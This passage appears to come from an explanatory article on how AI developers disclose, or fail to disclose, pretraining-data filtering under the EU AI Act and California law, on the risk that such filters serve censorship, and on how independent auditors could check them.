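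The completed forms show how little a developer has to reveal about filtering. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range available, and describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". Its section on illegal content says the measures "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" in the same section. Both companies answered "not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

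That section covers only illegal content. Virology papers and histories of massacres are legal, so a developer could delete every one of them without having to mention it on the form. The size ranges wouldn't reveal such a deletion either, because a developer ticks the same box for 11 trillion training tokens as for 60 trillion.

Developers don't always supply even the information the law requires. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they must list the websites that provided the most data, but the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found no developer that had named specific sites. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) grades 38 summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades are preliminary, and AIAL is a critic with its own reading of the law, but anyone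 can check some of the gaps. For example, OpenAI's summary for Astra, dated September, still lists only kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources.

Google publishes one summary for a whole family of models, even when the models' training differed significantly, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. In August, AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now also includes DeepSeek and ByteDance. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both measures.

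The EU gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. AIAL estimated that about 20 summaries were missing at that point, and said it was sharing its findings with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The office can also see more than the public can, because the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, including their methods of cleaning and filtering data, and to give it to the office on request.

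California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. They don't have to disclose how much data they removed or what effect this had, so a sentence such as "we filtered the data to improve safety" could arguably satisfy that part of the requirement. The law sets no penalties of its own.

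### The censor's use of the same tools

If the public can't see what a company filters, it has to trust the company's choice of targets. Ball and Hackemann argue that this trust is risky because the filtering methods work for any purpose. A classifier that finds papers on dangerous viruses can find articles about a protest if it is given different training examples. A keyword list is enough to remove text about a particular event, and a classifier could remove text that expresses a point of view.

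A government or company could intervene at three points to control a model. Instructions and output filters applied while the model is running are cheap and easy to change, but their effect is superficial. Post-training changes the model more deeply, though others can undo it. Filtering the pretraining data is the most difficult and expensive option, but it has the deepest effect, because the model can't supply the missing information unless someone later teaches it or puts it in a prompt.

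Censorship through data filtering may be the hardest kind to notice. When a chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the user learns that the subject is forbidden. A model that has never read about an event might give a vague or invented answer, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did with common health questions.

Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes mainly from China, where regulations require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering out problematic information and building a list of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. A model's output can also be censored even if its developer filters nothing. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in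 simplified Chinese, apparently because much of the available text in that script has passed through state censorship.

This is stronger evidence of an intention to filter than of what the filtering achieved. Most of the behaviour that researchers have observed, such as refusals and answers that disappear from the screen, comes from post-training or output filters. Pretraining filters also miss some text. A famous event appears in far more kinds of writing than a laboratory method does, so a keyword list may not be able to remove it completely. An obscure arrest or a local scandal would be much easier to remove.

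Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that they exaggerate, because governments can censor AI without these techniques by banning foreign models, and courts in democracies limit what a state can suppress. They reply that courts offer this protection only where the rule of law is strong and compliance can be verified. In the United States, the Constitution might even protect a private company that slants its own model. They want developers to open their data and methods to independent auditors, but they don't want alignment research to stop.

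### The case for narrow, documented filters

O'Brien and colleagues offer a different approach to filtering, in which the developer picks a narrow subject, describes how the filter works and measures what the model loses. They disclosed that their word list had about 6,000 terms and which classifier they used. A reader who suspects that such a filter has a hidden purpose can examine these details.

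The researchers also suggest that a company could preserve legitimate access by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology that only trusted users can reach. This would work because a filtered model can still use facts supplied in a prompt, but the company would still decide whom to trust.

In the researchers' own experiment, the word list removed many harmless documents even though its target was narrow. They could be relatively open about the filter because they targeted knowledge that is only close to the dangerous kind, a choice a company might not have. A precise list of terms for actual weapons could show someone who wanted to build one what to read about, so the filters with the best justification may also be the riskiest for a company to publish.

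### What an outside check would need

An auditor bound to secrecy could examine such a filter without publishing it. The auditor would need the written definition of what the filter targets, the word list or classifier, the threshold, and the number of documents before and after each step. The developer would also have to keep the removed documents, or at least a record of them, because the remaining dataset doesn't show what was removed.

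Reading a random sample of the removed text would reveal a clumsy filter but not a careful censor. O'Brien and colleagues filtered more than 400 million documents, so a removal rate of 8.42% means about 34 million deletions. Suppose 0.3% of those, or about 100,000 pages, concerned one political event. The chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them is:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

An auditor who found nothing political could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 100,000 political pages had been removed. Searching all of the removed text for particular names and events would be far more sensitive, as would comparing how often selected words appear before and after filtering. OpenAI used such a comparison to discover that its image filter had removed too many captions with the word "woman". Both methods work only for subjects the auditor thinks to check, so it would help to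 have auditors from several countries and political traditions.

Outsiders could check part of the filtering themselves if developers identified their sources more precisely. Common Crawl is public, but as AIAL points out, most developers don't state which version they used. With the version and a list of the pages the developer kept, anyone could work out which pages it had dropped. Fully open projects that publish their training data already make much of this possible.

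When a developer refuses to cooperate, outsiders can test only the finished model. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests with questions about suppressed events and disputed politics in many countries, since existing tests mostly cover narrow areas such as Chinese censorship. Such a test can show that a model doesn't answer, but the tester would need the training data to find out whether a filter removed the fact, post-training taught the model to withhold it, or the web never contained much about it.
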